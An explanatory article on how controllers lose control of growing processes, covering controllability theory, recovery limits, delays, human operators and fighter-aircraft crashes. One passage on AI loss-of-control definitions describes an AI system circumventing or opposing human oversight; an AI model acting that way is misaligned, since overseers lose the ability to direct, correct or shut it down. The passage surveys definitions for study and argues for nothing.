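# Irreversibility and loss of control in accelerating processes

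## What it means to have control and to lose it

A controller is a person, machine or institution that observes a process and acts on it. It loses control when it can no longer bring about the outcomes it chooses. Broken brakes or a sleeping operator can cause this, but it can also happen while the controller works as well as before, because the process has grown, sped up or become too hard to undo. Epidemics, reactors, fisheries and markets all provide examples, and writers on automation have worried about losing control of machines in these ways for more than sixty years.

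*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, is an early statement of that worry. Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, argued that people may be unable to correct a machine in time even if they could in principle. He was opposing a comfortable view of the day, that people can step in whenever they like because they build the machines. He granted that people may eventually understand anything a machine does, but this can happen long after the machine has finished. His plainest example is a driver who sees a wall and reacts too late to avoid hitting it.

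The power to stop a machine does not give an overseer control unless the overseer also learns in time that it should be stopped. Wiener compared the human overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand because the brain gets no signals about the body's position. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory running at full capacity can stop production on any day, but may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that it should have stopped six months earlier.

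Wiener concluded that human understanding of machines should advance in step with their performance, so that correction stays possible. He also concluded that where a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", people should be quite sure, before they start it, that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Wiener knew this was hard, and illustrated the difficulty with the story of the monkey's paw, whose owners get exactly what they wish for and regret it. He gave no measure of how fast is too fast, which requires some control theory.

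### State, input and growth

A car on a straight road illustrates most of the terms used to describe control. Its state consists of its position and speed. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) describes a state as the least information about the past needed to predict the past's effect on the future. How the car reached its current position and speed doesn't affect where it goes next. The inputs are whatever the driver can change, here the accelerator and the brake. A disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a patch of ice, affects the state without the driver choosing it. The driver uses feedback by repeatedly checking the speedometer and the road and adjusting the pedals in response. Without feedback, the driver could only follow a planned sequence of pedal movements and couldn't correct for disturbances.

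Left alone on a flat road, a car slows down. Other processes feed on themselves. Suppose weed covers *x* square metres of a large lake and every patch spreads at the same rate. Then

*dx/dt = ax*

where *a* is the growth rate. The covered area follows *x(t) = x(0)e^(at)*, and it doubles every *ln 2 / a*, or roughly 0.69 divided by *a*. At a growth rate of 0.1 per day the doubling time is 6.9 days, whether the weed covers a corner of the lake or half of it. The daily increase is another matter. A patch of 100 square metres adds about 10 square metres a day at first. After ten weeks it covers about 110,000 square metres and adds about 11,000 a day, though the growth rate has not changed at all.

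### Kalman's test and what it leaves out

Kalman's 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems* defined precisely what it means to be able to steer a system. Kalman called a state controllable if some input brings the system from that state to rest in a finite time, and a system completely controllable if every state is controllable. Gilbert (1963) quoted the definition in a form that is easier to remember, in which some control action can take the system from any initial state to any desired state in a finite time.

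Kalman also supplied a test for linear systems, in which effects stay proportional to their causes. The test lists the directions in which the input moves the state, first directly and then through the system's own motion, for as many steps as there are state variables. If these directions together cover every dimension of the state, the system is completely controllable. Mathematicians call the number of independent directions the rank, so this is called the rank test. The car passes if it has a reverse gear, because the pedals change its speed and the speed changes its position. Two identical leaky tanks with one shared tap fail, because the tap moves both levels together and cannot set the difference between them. Kalman's paper has an example of this kind.

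Now add a gardener to the lake:

*dx/dt = ax + bu*

Here *u* is the gardener's effort and *b* is the effect of one unit of effort on the covered area. With a single state variable the test shrinks to a glance at *b*. If *b* is anything other than zero, the system passes. The growth rate *a* plays no part in the verdict, and a short calculation shows why. To clear an initial area *x₀* by a deadline *T* with constant effort, the gardener needs

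*u = −ax₀ / [b(1 − e^(−aT))]*

where the minus sign means that the effort works against the growth. For 100 square metres, a growth rate of 0.1 per day and a deadline of one day, this comes to clearing weed at about 105 square metres a day. For a deadline of one hour the pace is about 2,400 square metres a day. If the gardener waits ten weeks and then wants the lake clear by the next evening, it is about 115,000. Raise the growth rate a hundredfold, so that the weed doubles in under two hours, and clearing the original patch in a day takes a pace of about 1,000. The answer is a finite number every time, so every state counts as controllable. Kalman proved the general version: a controller can return a completely controllable linear system to rest in as short a time as it likes.

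No gardener can clear 115,000 square metres in a day, but the definition of controllability requires only that a suitable input exist. It doesn't limit the size of that input or consider how late it arrives or how well the controller knows the state. Limiting the input can make a controllable system uncontrollable. The textbook treatment *Classical controllability* gives one of the simplest examples, a system *dx/dt = u* in which *u* may only take values between 0 and 1. The state can rise or stay constant, but the controller cannot bring it from 1 back to 0.

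Kalman cited a result showing that a controller with limited inputs can bring a system to rest only from a bounded range of states along the directions in which the system grows by itself. Outside that range, the system runs away even if it passes the rank test for controllability. He closed the paper by asking how much information control requires, and whether one could treat controllability as a quantity instead of a yes-or-no property. Real controllers have limited force, act late and rely on imperfect measurements. An accelerating process can therefore pass the rank test at every moment and still escape control, because the test doesn't account for these limits.

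### Control as setting and reaching goals

Kalman's definition requires equations that describe the system, and we don't have these for a school or a government. For such cases, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes goals that would be met whatever anyone did, such as the sun rising, and goals met by luck.

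They hold that control has four requirements. A controller must be able to set goals and replace those that prove unreachable. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs enough capacity to counter disturbances from its surroundings, a condition the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby named requisite variety. And if it works through others, as a company works through its staff, their goals must be compatible enough with its own where the two overlap.

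Capacity is the requirement that matters most for accelerating processes, and it includes how often a controller takes measurements as well as how strong it is. A heating system that copes with a mild winter may fail in a blizzard because it lacks power. One whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year will fail however powerful the boiler. How much capacity is enough depends on the weather, so a controller can become inadequate without changing. Chin and colleagues make the same point about societies, whose capacity to correct themselves may be enough today but not tomorrow.

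They also insist that control comes in levels and belongs to somebody in particular. When a delivery driver steals the truck, the driver is in control and the company is not. The iceberg opened five of the *Titanic*'s watertight compartments, and the ship sank. Had it opened only four, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but kept the ship afloat. Even after the sinking, some passengers achieved their higher goal of reaching America alive, but not the lesser one of arriving on time with their luggage. Saying that control "was lost" is therefore incomplete without saying who lost it and over what.

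Chin and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" in their definition to the context, so almost any missed target can count as some loss of control. They accept much of this, since they hold that nobody ever has absolute control and that losing some need not do any harm. But their definition lacks the kind of threshold that a bounded set of recoverable states provides. The two approaches work best together, because the definition specifies what the controller has to be able to do, and control theory can sometimes show when it no longer can.

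Most writing on AI uses "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean a failure to constrain an AI system. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines it more strictly, as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) gives a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, in which the operator can no longer prevent or constrain unintended outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state.

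People can lose control in the wide sense without losing it in the narrow sense. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates active loss of control, in which an AI system circumvents or opposes human oversight, from passive loss, in which people hand it important decisions out of trust or under competitive pressure. In the passive case, the system might obey every command it receives, so nobody has failed to constrain it, but the people concerned may no longer be able to get what they want. Only the wide sense also fits an epidemic or a bank run. The narrow sense is a special case of it, in which the process is an AI system and the goal is to direct it or switch it off.

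### Irreversibility and the point of no return

These AI definitions also differ on a smaller point, whether control can be regained and by whom. One requires that nobody be able to regain it, another only that the operator be unable to. According to ASIS's *2026 international safety report*, a security association's account of the latest edition of Bengio's assessment, regaining control could be expensive or worse. The word "irreversible" covers all of these situations, so it helps to distinguish them.

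Some things are physically impossible to undo, such as the burning of a manuscript's only copy. Others are possible to undo but impractical. A country could re-lay its railways to a different gauge, but the expense and years of disruption would be more than it could bear. A third kind is beyond this controller but within another's power, such as a kitchen fire that has outgrown the household's extinguisher but that the fire brigade can still put out. The distinction matters because more money or time may help with the railway, and calling the fire brigade may help with the fire, but neither can restore the manuscript. A case can also change from one kind to another, since a fire that the brigade could have stopped at ten o'clock may be beyond the brigade by eleven.

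The recoverable region is the set of states from which a controller, with the force it has, can still bring the process back. The point of no return is the moment the process leaves that region. Pilots used the phrase first, for the point in a flight after which the aircraft no longer has enough fuel to return to the airfield it left. A pilot who passes it may still be able to land somewhere else, so a point of no return is always relative to a particular outcome. The intervention window is the time left for the controller to begin an action that would still succeed. It closes before the point of no return because actions take time to have an effect.

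Wiener's driver shows how these ideas fit together. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) towards a wall 80 metres away, and its brakes take 8 metres per second off its speed every second. Stopping takes 25 metres, so the recoverable region at this speed is everything more than 25 metres from the wall. The car reaches the edge of that region in 2.75 seconds. If the brakes take hold one second after the driver first sees the wall, the intervention window is 1.75 seconds, although the wall itself is four seconds away. Stopping distance rises with the square of speed, so at twice the speed, with the same brakes and an equally alert driver, the car needs 100 metres to stop and is already past its point of no return at 80 metres from the wall. For a process that compounds, the window follows from a formula in growth rate, force and delay.

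## When corrective force is limited and the process compounds

A gardener who can clear at most 10 square metres of weed a day can get rid of a small patch but not a large one. To find the boundary, write *u* for the area the gardener clears per day and *U* for the most the gardener can clear. The covered area then changes at the rate

*dx/dt = ax − u*, with *u* between 0 and *U*

The weed adds *ax* square metres a day, so the patch shrinks only if *U* is greater than *ax*. The gardener can therefore bring the weed back only while the patch is smaller than

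*U/a*

At a growth rate of 0.1 per day, this limit is 100 square metres. A patch of exactly that size adds 10 square metres a day and the gardener clears 10, so its size stays the same. Any larger patch keeps growing however hard the gardener works, and it grows by more each day. The recoverable region is everything below *U/a*.

With the gardener at full effort from a starting area *x₀*, the solution is

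*x(t) = U/a + (x₀ − U/a)e^(at)*

so the distance between the patch and the limit compounds at rate *a*, on whichever side the patch starts. A patch of 50 square metres disappears in a week. One of 99 takes 46 days, and in the same 46 days one of 101 grows to 200. A gardener who is slowly winning against 99 square metres will lose if the wind carries in another two.

### How long the controller can wait

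Suppose nobody touches the weed at first. It reaches the limit when *x₀e^(at)* equals *U/a*, which takes *(1/a) ln(U/(ax₀))* days. If the gardener has to hire a boat and crew, and they arrive *d* days after the call, the call has to come at least *d* days before that. The intervention window is therefore

*W = (1/a) ln(U/(ax₀)) − d*

In one example, a weed covers 1 square metre, and a crew that can clear 10 square metres a day needs 14 days to start. At a growth rate of 0.1 per day, the weed reaches the limit of 100 square metres after 46 days, so the window is 32 days. At 0.2 per day, it reaches the limit of 50 square metres in under 20 days, and the window is 5.6 days. Doubling the growth rate cuts the window more than fivefold, mostly because the delay stays at two weeks while the weed grows faster. If the crew could start at once, doubling the growth rate would shrink the window only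 by a factor of about 2.4.

| Growth rate (per day) | Doubling time | Limit *U/a* | Window | Area when the window closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.9 days | 200 m² | 92 days | 99 m² |
| 0.1 | 6.9 days | 100 m² | 32 days | 25 m² |
| 0.2 | 3.5 days | 50 m² | 5.6 days | 3 m² |
| 0.3 | 2.3 days | 33 m² | none | 0.5 m² |

The last column is *(U/a)e^(−ad)*, the largest patch at which calling the crew still works. At a growth rate of 0.2 per day, the gardener has to call by the time the weed covers 3 square metres, an area the crew could clear in a morning if they were already there. At 0.3 per day, even calling at the start is too late.

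By the same formula, doubling the size of the crew lengthens the window by one doubling time, while each day cut from the delay lengthens it by one day at any growth rate. A prompt response therefore matters more, relative to a strong one, when the process is faster. At 0.05 per day, doubling the crew gives the gardener 14 more days and halving the delay gives 7. At 0.2 per day, doubling the crew gives only 3.5 more days, and halving the delay still gives 7.

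A growing process has a limit of this kind only if it can outgrow the corrective force before it runs out of room. In a small pond, the weed slows down as it runs out of open water. If its growth rate is proportional to the fraction of open water left, a pond of *K* square metres never gains more than *aK/4* square metres of weed in a day. At *a* = 0.1 per day, a gardener who can clear 10 square metres a day can therefore clear any pond smaller than 400 square metres, however overgrown.

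The model also assumes that the gardener removes a fixed area per day. A treatment that killed a fixed share of the weed each day would work on a patch of any size, as long as that share exceeded the growth rate. Many responses grow with the problem at first but stop growing once the staff are fully occupied, as when health workers trace the contacts of infected people.

### When the controller's force grows too

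The gardener might also keep hiring. Suppose the most the crew can clear starts at *U₀* and compounds at a rate *b*, so that it is *U₀e^(bt)* after *t* days. The limit becomes

*U₀/(a − b)*

and the window formula changes in the same way, with *a − b* in place of *a*. Only the difference between the two growth rates matters. Weed growing at 0.2 per day against a crew growing at 0.1 leaves the gardener the same 32 days as weed growing at 0.1 against a crew of fixed size. As *b* approaches *a*, the limit rises without bound, and once *b* is at least as large as *a* there is no limit. The crew eventually catches up with any patch.

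This is the formal version of a common reply to worries about accelerating threats, that whatever speeds up the threat will speed up the defence too. The mathematics supports the reply, but under demanding assumptions. The force has to compound, and merely growing isn't enough. If the crew's capacity rises by a fixed amount *r* per day each day, the limit is

*U₀/a + r/a²*

which is higher than before but still finite, and doubling the growth rate of the weed divides the second term by four. The force must also go on compounding until it has caught up, and the process must not damage it in the meantime, as an epidemic does when it infects nurses.

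Even when all this holds, the process can grow enormously before the corrective force stops it. Suppose the weed and the crew both grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, starting from 1,000 square metres of weed and a crew that clears 10 square metres a day. The crew clears the last of the weed on day 100. On day 95, however, the weed covers about 8,900 square kilometres, and the crew is clearing nearly 1,800 square kilometres a day. A defence that starts far behind but grows as fast as the process removes the point of no return in theory, but few real lakes or crews could reach these sizes.

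### Growth that keeps getting faster

Some processes outpace even exponential growth, because the growth rate itself rises as the process gets larger. If it rises in proportion to size, then

*dx/dt = cx² − u*

and the controller can bring the process back only from below *√(U/c)*. Left alone, the process follows *x(t) = x₀/(1 − cx₀t)*, which becomes infinite at time *1/(cx₀)*. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true before then, but it can hold for long enough to matter.

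With *c* = 0.01 and the same starting patch, crew and delay as before, the weed first grows by 1 per cent a day and takes 50 days to double. The next doubling takes 25 days and the one after that 12.5. The weed reaches the limit of about 32 square metres on day 97, three days before the formula gives an infinite area. The window closes on day 83, when the patch covers less than 6 square metres. For the first 80 days the weed grows more slowly than in the mildest row of the table, so a gardener who judged the danger by the current growth rate would have seen little reason to call for help.

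Doubling the crew postpones the deadline by less than a day, and even an unlimited crew would postpone it by only about three days. Even if the crew also compounds, at whatever rate, a large enough patch will grow beyond its control before the crew has had time to grow.

### Several variables at once

A generator or an aircraft has several state variables, so its recoverable region is an area or a volume instead of an interval. In *Power System Supplementary Damping Controllers in the Presence of Saturation*, Raoufat, Tomsovic and Djouadi (2017) use the standard term "null controllable region" for the states from which the system can be steered to rest. They cite a theorem that, like the result Kalman cited, limits the region only in the directions in which the system grows by itself. For a single growing variable, the boundary is *U/a*.

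Raoufat and colleagues simulated a generator connected to a large power grid. Without control, the generator swings about 1.2 times a second, and the swings double in size roughly every three seconds. A short circuit pushes it away from its resting state, and longer faults push it further. With a controller designed by a standard method that ignored the force limit, the generator recovered from faults of up to 0.081 seconds. They then designed a controller that accounted for the limit, and the generator survived faults of up to 0.109 seconds, a third longer with the same maximum force. The null controllable region is the set of states from which the best possible controller could recover the system. A real controller may lose the system well inside that region, and the part from which it does recover the system is called its domain of attraction.

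The size of the region can serve as a measure of control, the sort of quantity Kalman had asked about. *On Controllable Abundance Of Saturated-input Linear Discrete Systems* (Zhao, 2017) proposes such a measure, based on the volume of the states that a controller can bring to rest within a given number of steps. If the weed grows at 0.1 per day, the gardener can clear at most 50 square metres within a week, 95 within a month, and never more than 100. These areas shrink as the weed grows faster, while the result of Kalman's test stays the same.

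Bringing a process back is of little use if it does unbearable damage on the way. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, address this with the viability kernel, the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system within acceptable bounds forever. Suppose people can swim in the lake as long as weed covers less than 500 square metres. If the weed grows at 0.1 per day and a fixed crew clears 10 square metres a day, the kernel contains only patches of up to 100 square metres. A patch of 150 is still within the swimming limit, but it will pass 500 after three weeks even if the crew works at full effort. The kernel also excludes some recoverable states. If weed and crew both grow at 0.2 per day, a crew that starts at 10 square metres a day can clear a patch of 200 in 20 days,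 but the weed first spreads to about 1,000 square metres.

Kittel and colleagues illustrate these regions with ducklings on a river. In the nest, the ducklings are safe without effort. In the calmer water, they can hold their place by swimming against the current, but they can't climb back up a waterfall. Below some of the falls, they can stay safe in pools for as long as they keep swimming, but they can never return to the nest. Further down are stretches from which they can't reach safe water, which the paper calls trenches. People who talk about a single point of no return can easily overlook the pools, where a controller can still meet its goal but can never again stop working to do so.

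### The JAS-39 crashes

Some machines stay balanced only because a controller keeps correcting them. Engineers call a system unstable if it moves away from its resting state on its own. In *Respect the Unstable* (1989), the control engineer Gunter Stein urged his colleagues to take the practical limits on controlling such systems more seriously. Karl J. Åström of Lund University later recalled the comments of young control scientists who had believed that the only things that mattered were controllability and observability (whether a controller can work out the state from its measurements).

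In the printed lecture, Stein (2003) argued that an unstable system under limited control can only be locally stable, meaning that it recovers from small disturbances but not from large ones. The reasoning is the same as for the gardener's limit of *U/a*. The system's outward push increases with distance, while the control can push back only up to a fixed amount. The limit applies however the controller chooses its actions. Stein added that stability is also only local when the limit is on how fast the control can change. A control that starts from zero and can increase by at most *r* per second behaves like the crew that grows by a fixed amount, and can correct only deviations smaller than *r/a²*.

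Designers make some fighter aircraft unstable to improve their performance and manoeuvrability. A computer keeps them level by constantly moving the control surfaces, the hinged panels that steer the aircraft. One example is the Swedish JAS-39 Gripen, built by Saab. According to Stein, it diverged about half as fast as the X-29, an American research aircraft, which would mean that a deviation could double in roughly a quarter of a second. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, on one of its first flights. Stein attributes the crash to unstable oscillations in which the machinery moving the control surfaces had reached its limits. Saab redesigned the control laws, the rules by which the computer moves the surfaces.

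On 8 August 1993 a production aircraft crashed during a display over central Stockholm, with the same pilot at the controls. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK), describes the crash in detail. As the pilot came out of a slow turn at about 270 metres, the aircraft rolled faster than in practice and went past level. The pilot corrected with a large stick movement, and the control surfaces began moving at their maximum speed. They lagged increasingly behind the commands, so each correction came late and set off a larger one. When the pilot pulled the stick back, the stabilising computer's late corrections were pushing the same way, and the nose shot up. Stabilising the aircraft now required more and more movement from surfaces already moving at full speed, and eventually more than their mechanical limits allowed. The aircraft became uncontrollable about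 2.5 seconds after leaving the turn, too low to recover, and the pilot ejected. About fifteen people on the ground reported injuries, most of them slight.

The lag grew so suddenly because the control surfaces can only move so fast. When a pilot makes small movements, the surfaces follow almost at once. If the movements are large and quickly reversed, the surfaces are still travelling one way when the stick has already gone the other. The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) explains that a slight increase in the pilot's movements can trigger this change, and that in a modern aircraft the pilot may feel no sign of it. It quotes an analysis of the Stockholm crash in which the effective delay between moving the stick and the aircraft's pitching response rose from under 100 milliseconds to around 800. In the gardener's model, with a growth rate of 3 per second,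 a delay of 0.1 seconds shrinks the recoverable region by about a quarter, and a delay of 0.8 seconds shrinks it by more than nine-tenths. An aircraft is far more complicated than the model, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest how a controller can suddenly lose most of its margin without losing any strength.

The aircraft had a warning light for surfaces moving at their maximum speed. The designers had delayed all warnings by about a second to avoid false alarms, and in Stockholm the light came on when the pilot no longer had enough control to correct the aircraft. SHK described the aircraft's behaviour as a "cliff-effect", with normal handling up to the edge and none beyond it. Saab's landing simulations had shown that the pilot had to work very hard just to keep control if the wing surfaces spent more than about 2 per cent of the time at their maximum speed.

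The crash was only partly a case of a process outgrowing its controller. Everything on board except a map display worked as designed, but SHK faulted the design for letting a pilot command more than the control surfaces could deliver. Saab's engineers had known that the aircraft could stall in this way, but had judged that no pilot would fly so as to cause it. Much of the disturbance also came from the pilot's own corrections, which used up the surface movement that the stabilising computer needed. SHK stressed that even an aerodynamically stable aircraft can have an unstable control system. This aircraft's aerodynamic instability made matters worse because the computer needed the surfaces constantly. The aircraft went into regular production after another redesign, although Stein had pointed out after the first crash that a controller that demands less movement from the surfaces must also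 perform less well.

Other aircraft have had the same problem as Saab's. The National Research Council found that control surfaces were moving at their maximum speed in most of the severe oscillations for which flight recordings exist. One American team expected the trouble and tried to approach it step by step. It was testing whether an F-14 fighter could still refuel in flight using a backup control system that cut the top speed of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The pilot gradually approached the tanker's refuelling basket, and the aircraft handled well until it was about 5 feet away. On contact it went out of control and ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. Recordings from a second incident of the same kind showed that the pilot's control movements tripled in the last seconds, when the aim changed from holding formation to hitting the centre of the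 basket.

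## Delay, information and the limits of the operator

A controller with ample force can still fail by acting on old information. Suppose the gardener now has as large a crew as anyone could want, and wishes to keep exactly 50 square metres of weed for the fish to spawn in. At a growth rate of 0.1 per day, this means clearing 5 square metres a day, and a little more or less to correct any deviation from 50, which would otherwise compound. Write *x* for the deviation, and suppose the gardener judges it from aerial photographs that are *d* days old. If the daily correction is *k* times the deviation in the latest photograph, then

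*dx/dt = ax − kx(t − d)*

Engineers call *k* the gain. It has to be greater than *a*, or the correction never catches up with the growth. If it is too high, the crew goes on cutting hard in response to a photograph of weed that it has already removed. The patch shrinks well below 50, the next photographs prompt the opposite mistake, and each swing is larger than the last. The highest gain that works lies between 1/*d* and 1.57/*d*, so it falls as the delay lengthens. It meets the lowest gain that works when

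*ad = 1*

With photographs two days old, the gardener can use any gain from 0.10 to 0.72 per day. With photographs eight days old, only gains from 0.10 to 0.14 work, and at ten days or more, no gain works. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) proves that every gain fails once the delay reaches 1/*a*, about 1.44 doubling times. A larger crew would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited force.

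### What prediction can recover

The gardener can do better by using the two-week-old photograph, the growth rate and a log of what the crew has cut to calculate today's deviation, then correcting that instead of the deviation in the photograph. Kunisch and Rodrigues use the same remedy for more complicated processes, such as a substance that reacts while it spreads. Their controller predicts what the state will be when its action takes effect. With an exact model and no disturbances, prediction removes the limit on delay.

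No prediction can include a disturbance that nobody has seen. If a flood washes in 10 square metres of weed just after the photograph, it will have grown to about 40 by the time the gardener can respond two weeks later. Every such disturbance grows by a factor of *e^(ad)* before the correction starts. That factor is 2.7 when *ad* is 1 and 20 when it is 3.

Errors in the model also make delay harder to compensate for. A Smith predictor, a common way to handle delay, runs a model alongside the real process. It takes the latest measurement, subtracts the model's prediction of that measurement, and adds the model's estimate of the state without the delay. If the model is exact, the measurement and its prediction cancel, and the controller can work as though there were no delay. Any mismatch enters the feedback as an error, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*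 (2026) explains. In a process that grows by itself, even a tiny mismatch can compound. *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022) accordingly excludes most unstable systems from the claim that a designer using a Smith predictor can ignore the delay.

Other kinds of predictor can steady an unstable process, but only if the model is good. *Delay-Robustness of Linear Predictor Feedback Without Restriction on Delay Rate* (2012) works through a case in which *ad* is 1, the point at which simple feedback stops working. By its formula, a predictor that shrinks deviations as fast as they would otherwise grow is certain to work if the true delay stays within about 10 per cent of the assumed one. If the predictor shrinks them four times as fast, the margin falls to 4 per cent. These are cautious bounds for a delay that varies, and the controller can tolerate a constant error about twice as large.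 When the process is unstable, there is also a limit to the range of delays that any one linear controller with fixed settings can tolerate, according to *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019). Prediction therefore helps much more with a long delay that the controller knows than with an uncertain one.

### How fast a process people can steady by hand

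People seem to predict in this way without noticing. Many researchers believe that the nervous system uses internal models of the body and its surroundings to make up for its own delays. *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research* (Jex, McDonnell and Phatak, 1966) describes a way to measure how fast a process can grow before a person can no longer keep up with it. The operator tries to steady a system with a single growing variable, much like the deviation in the gardener's patch. The equipment automatically makes the system more and more unstable, and the result is the growth rate at which the operator loses control.

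Jex and colleagues used control theory and measurements of operators' responses to check that the task constrained people as intended. They found that the critical growth rate depends mainly on the operator's effective time delay while tracking, as the limit *ad* = 1 would suggest. They thought the task could help measure workload and compare displays. Later researchers installed it in a car to detect drunk drivers.

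Allen, Hogue and Parseghian review this and earlier work in *Control of Unstable Systems* and give the limits as divergence time constants. The time constant is 1/*a*, the time a deviation takes to grow 2.7-fold.

| Operator | Shortest manageable time constant | Doubling time | Growth in half a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 0.5 s | 0.35 s | 2.7-fold |
| Well practised | 0.3 s | 0.21 s | 5-fold |
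| Best, with a steering wheel | 0.2 s | 0.14 s | 12-fold |
| Best, with a stiff aircraft stick | 0.15 s | 0.10 s | 28-fold |

If the best operators behaved like the gardener with a fixed gain, a limit of 0.15 seconds would mean that their effective delay was at most 0.15 seconds. The last two rows differ because the operators used different controls, so equipment accounts for part of the limit.

Allen and colleagues warn that all these figures are too optimistic for an operator who is taken by surprise. People in the experiments knew that the system was unstable and were already correcting it. When a system changes suddenly, operators at first keep controlling it in the old way. They then have to notice the change, identify it and adapt to it before they can refine their control. In laboratory tests of simple changes, noticing alone took between 0.5 and 3 seconds. With more complicated systems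 it took several seconds, and poorly trained operators may need much longer. At a time constant of 0.3 seconds, a deviation grows fivefold in half a second and about 22,000-fold in three. In practice it becomes too large for the available force to correct long before three seconds have passed, so an operator who could have steadied the system indefinitely may start too late to recover it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system can face the same difficulty.

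Hard braking can put an ordinary driver in this position. If the rear wheels lock before the front ones, they stop resisting sideways movement and the car tends to spin. Allen and colleagues calculated a time constant of about 0.27 seconds for a typical front-wheel-drive car at 40 miles an hour, much shorter than an inexperienced operator can control. In their model, a driver who keeps steering as usual loses control however strongly they correct. To keep control, the driver has to look further ahead, stop correcting small errors in lane position and respond more to the felt motion of the car. Even then, only a narrow range of steering responses works. But because the car is slowing down, the driver needs to hold it straight for only about five seconds.

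They also tested drivers on a closed course. The drivers approached at about 40 miles an hour and had to stop within 180 feet without leaving a 12-foot lane. They knew that the car's behaviour would vary but not how or why. The experimenters changed the balance of the brakes between runs, and the cars ended up pointing furthest off course when the rear wheels were most likely to lock. Drivers could still ease off the brakes to keep the wheels from locking, so the test measured their braking habits as well as their ability to control a spin.

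### Bode's integral and the broomstick

Reaction time isn't the only limit on how well feedback can work. Stein's lecture explains another with a result of the engineer Hendrik Bode. Imagine disturbing a system at different frequencies, from slow drifts to rapid shaking. At each frequency *ω*, the sensitivity *S* compares the error with feedback to the error without it. Feedback reduces disturbances where *S* is below 1 and amplifies them where *S* is above 1. For a process with one variable growing at rate *a*, Bode's integral is

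*∫ ln S(ω) dω = πa*

taken over all frequencies from zero upwards. If nothing in the process or controller grows by itself, the total is zero, so every improvement at one frequency costs an equal worsening elsewhere. If something does grow, the worsening always exceeds the improvement. Stein called the quantity "dirt", and compared the designer to a ditch digger who can move it from place to place but never get rid of any.

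On paper, a designer could spread the dirt so thinly over very high frequencies that it did no harm. Real equipment responds predictably only up to some frequency, which Stein called the available bandwidth. Nearly all the dirt has to fit below it. Writing *Ω* for this bandwidth, the amplification must reach at least

*e^(πa/Ω)*

at some frequency, however clever the controller. The growth rate matters only in relation to the bandwidth, so a process twice as fast is no harder to control if the equipment is twice as fast too.

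A broomstick balanced on the palm illustrates this. A stick of length *L* with its weight at the top topples at a growth rate of *√(g/L)*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, so shorter sticks fall faster. Stein took a person's available bandwidth to be about 2 cycles a second, or 12.6 radians a second. Some disturbances must then grow at least 2.2-fold with a one-metre stick, 4.2-fold with a 30-centimetre stick and 12-fold with a 10-centimetre stick. With the shortest stick, the slightest flaw in the person's timing is enough to drop it. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) recommends trying the experiment with an extendable stick. It also notes that the place where the person senses the stick's motion matters, and suggests trying again with one eye closed or in a darker room.

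### The X-29 and the X-59

The X-29 had forward-swept wings and was unstable below the speed of sound. In some conditions its growth rate reached 6 per second, so a deviation doubled in 0.12 seconds. Flying it by hand would have been like balancing a stick one foot long. Stein estimated the available bandwidth at 40 radians a second. The designers also wanted good control of movements up to 3 radians a second, which meant accepting more amplification of disturbances at higher frequencies. With these numbers, Bode's integral implies that disturbances at some frequencies are unavoidably amplified by a factor of about 1.75.

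Military specifications called for a phase margin of at least 45 degrees. The phase margin is the extra lag that a feedback loop can take before it becomes unstable, measured as part of a 360-degree cycle. Stein's idealised controller could achieve at most 35 degrees. Several design teams had already worked on the problem with advanced software, and according to Stein they argued for years about what the others were doing wrong. None found an acceptable controller, and the X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement. Measurements in flight closely matched the controller Stein had derived from the integral. Stein suggested as a rule of thumb that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate, but for the X-29 it was less than seven times.

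NASA has since re-examined this analysis for the X-59, an aircraft designed to fly faster than sound without a loud boom. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) confirms the X-29's available bandwidth of 40 radians a second. Grauer's models attribute this limit mainly to the machinery that moved the control surfaces and to the control law, whereas Stein had attributed it to the bending of the airframe and the computer's sampling rate. Part of the control law that anticipated the aircraft's motion had raised the bandwidth from about 25 to 40, so hardware alone doesn't fix the available bandwidth, contrary to what Stein had supposed. In the models, at nine-tenths of the speed of sound, a phase margin of 35 degrees allows only about 43 milliseconds of extra delay before the control loop becomes unstable, and 45 degrees would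 allow 55.

The X-59 is only about half as unstable as the X-29, with a growth rate of up to 3.1 per second, but it is not much easier to control, because its airframe also starts to vibrate at about half the frequency, which leaves less room for corrections. Its engineers struggled to meet the usual military margins in some conditions and worked out lower ones that suited the aircraft and its mission. When Grauer applied Stein's method to 203 flight conditions, using a bandwidth estimated from the hardware, the predictions were too optimistic. Fitting the curve to the results gave a pessimistic picture, although direct calculation showed acceptable margins. Grauer concludes that the integral gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design, where engineers still prefer detailed models and simulations. It can still show early, and with little work, that a project will be difficult, which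 would have spared the X-29 teams some of their arguments.

### How much information control needs

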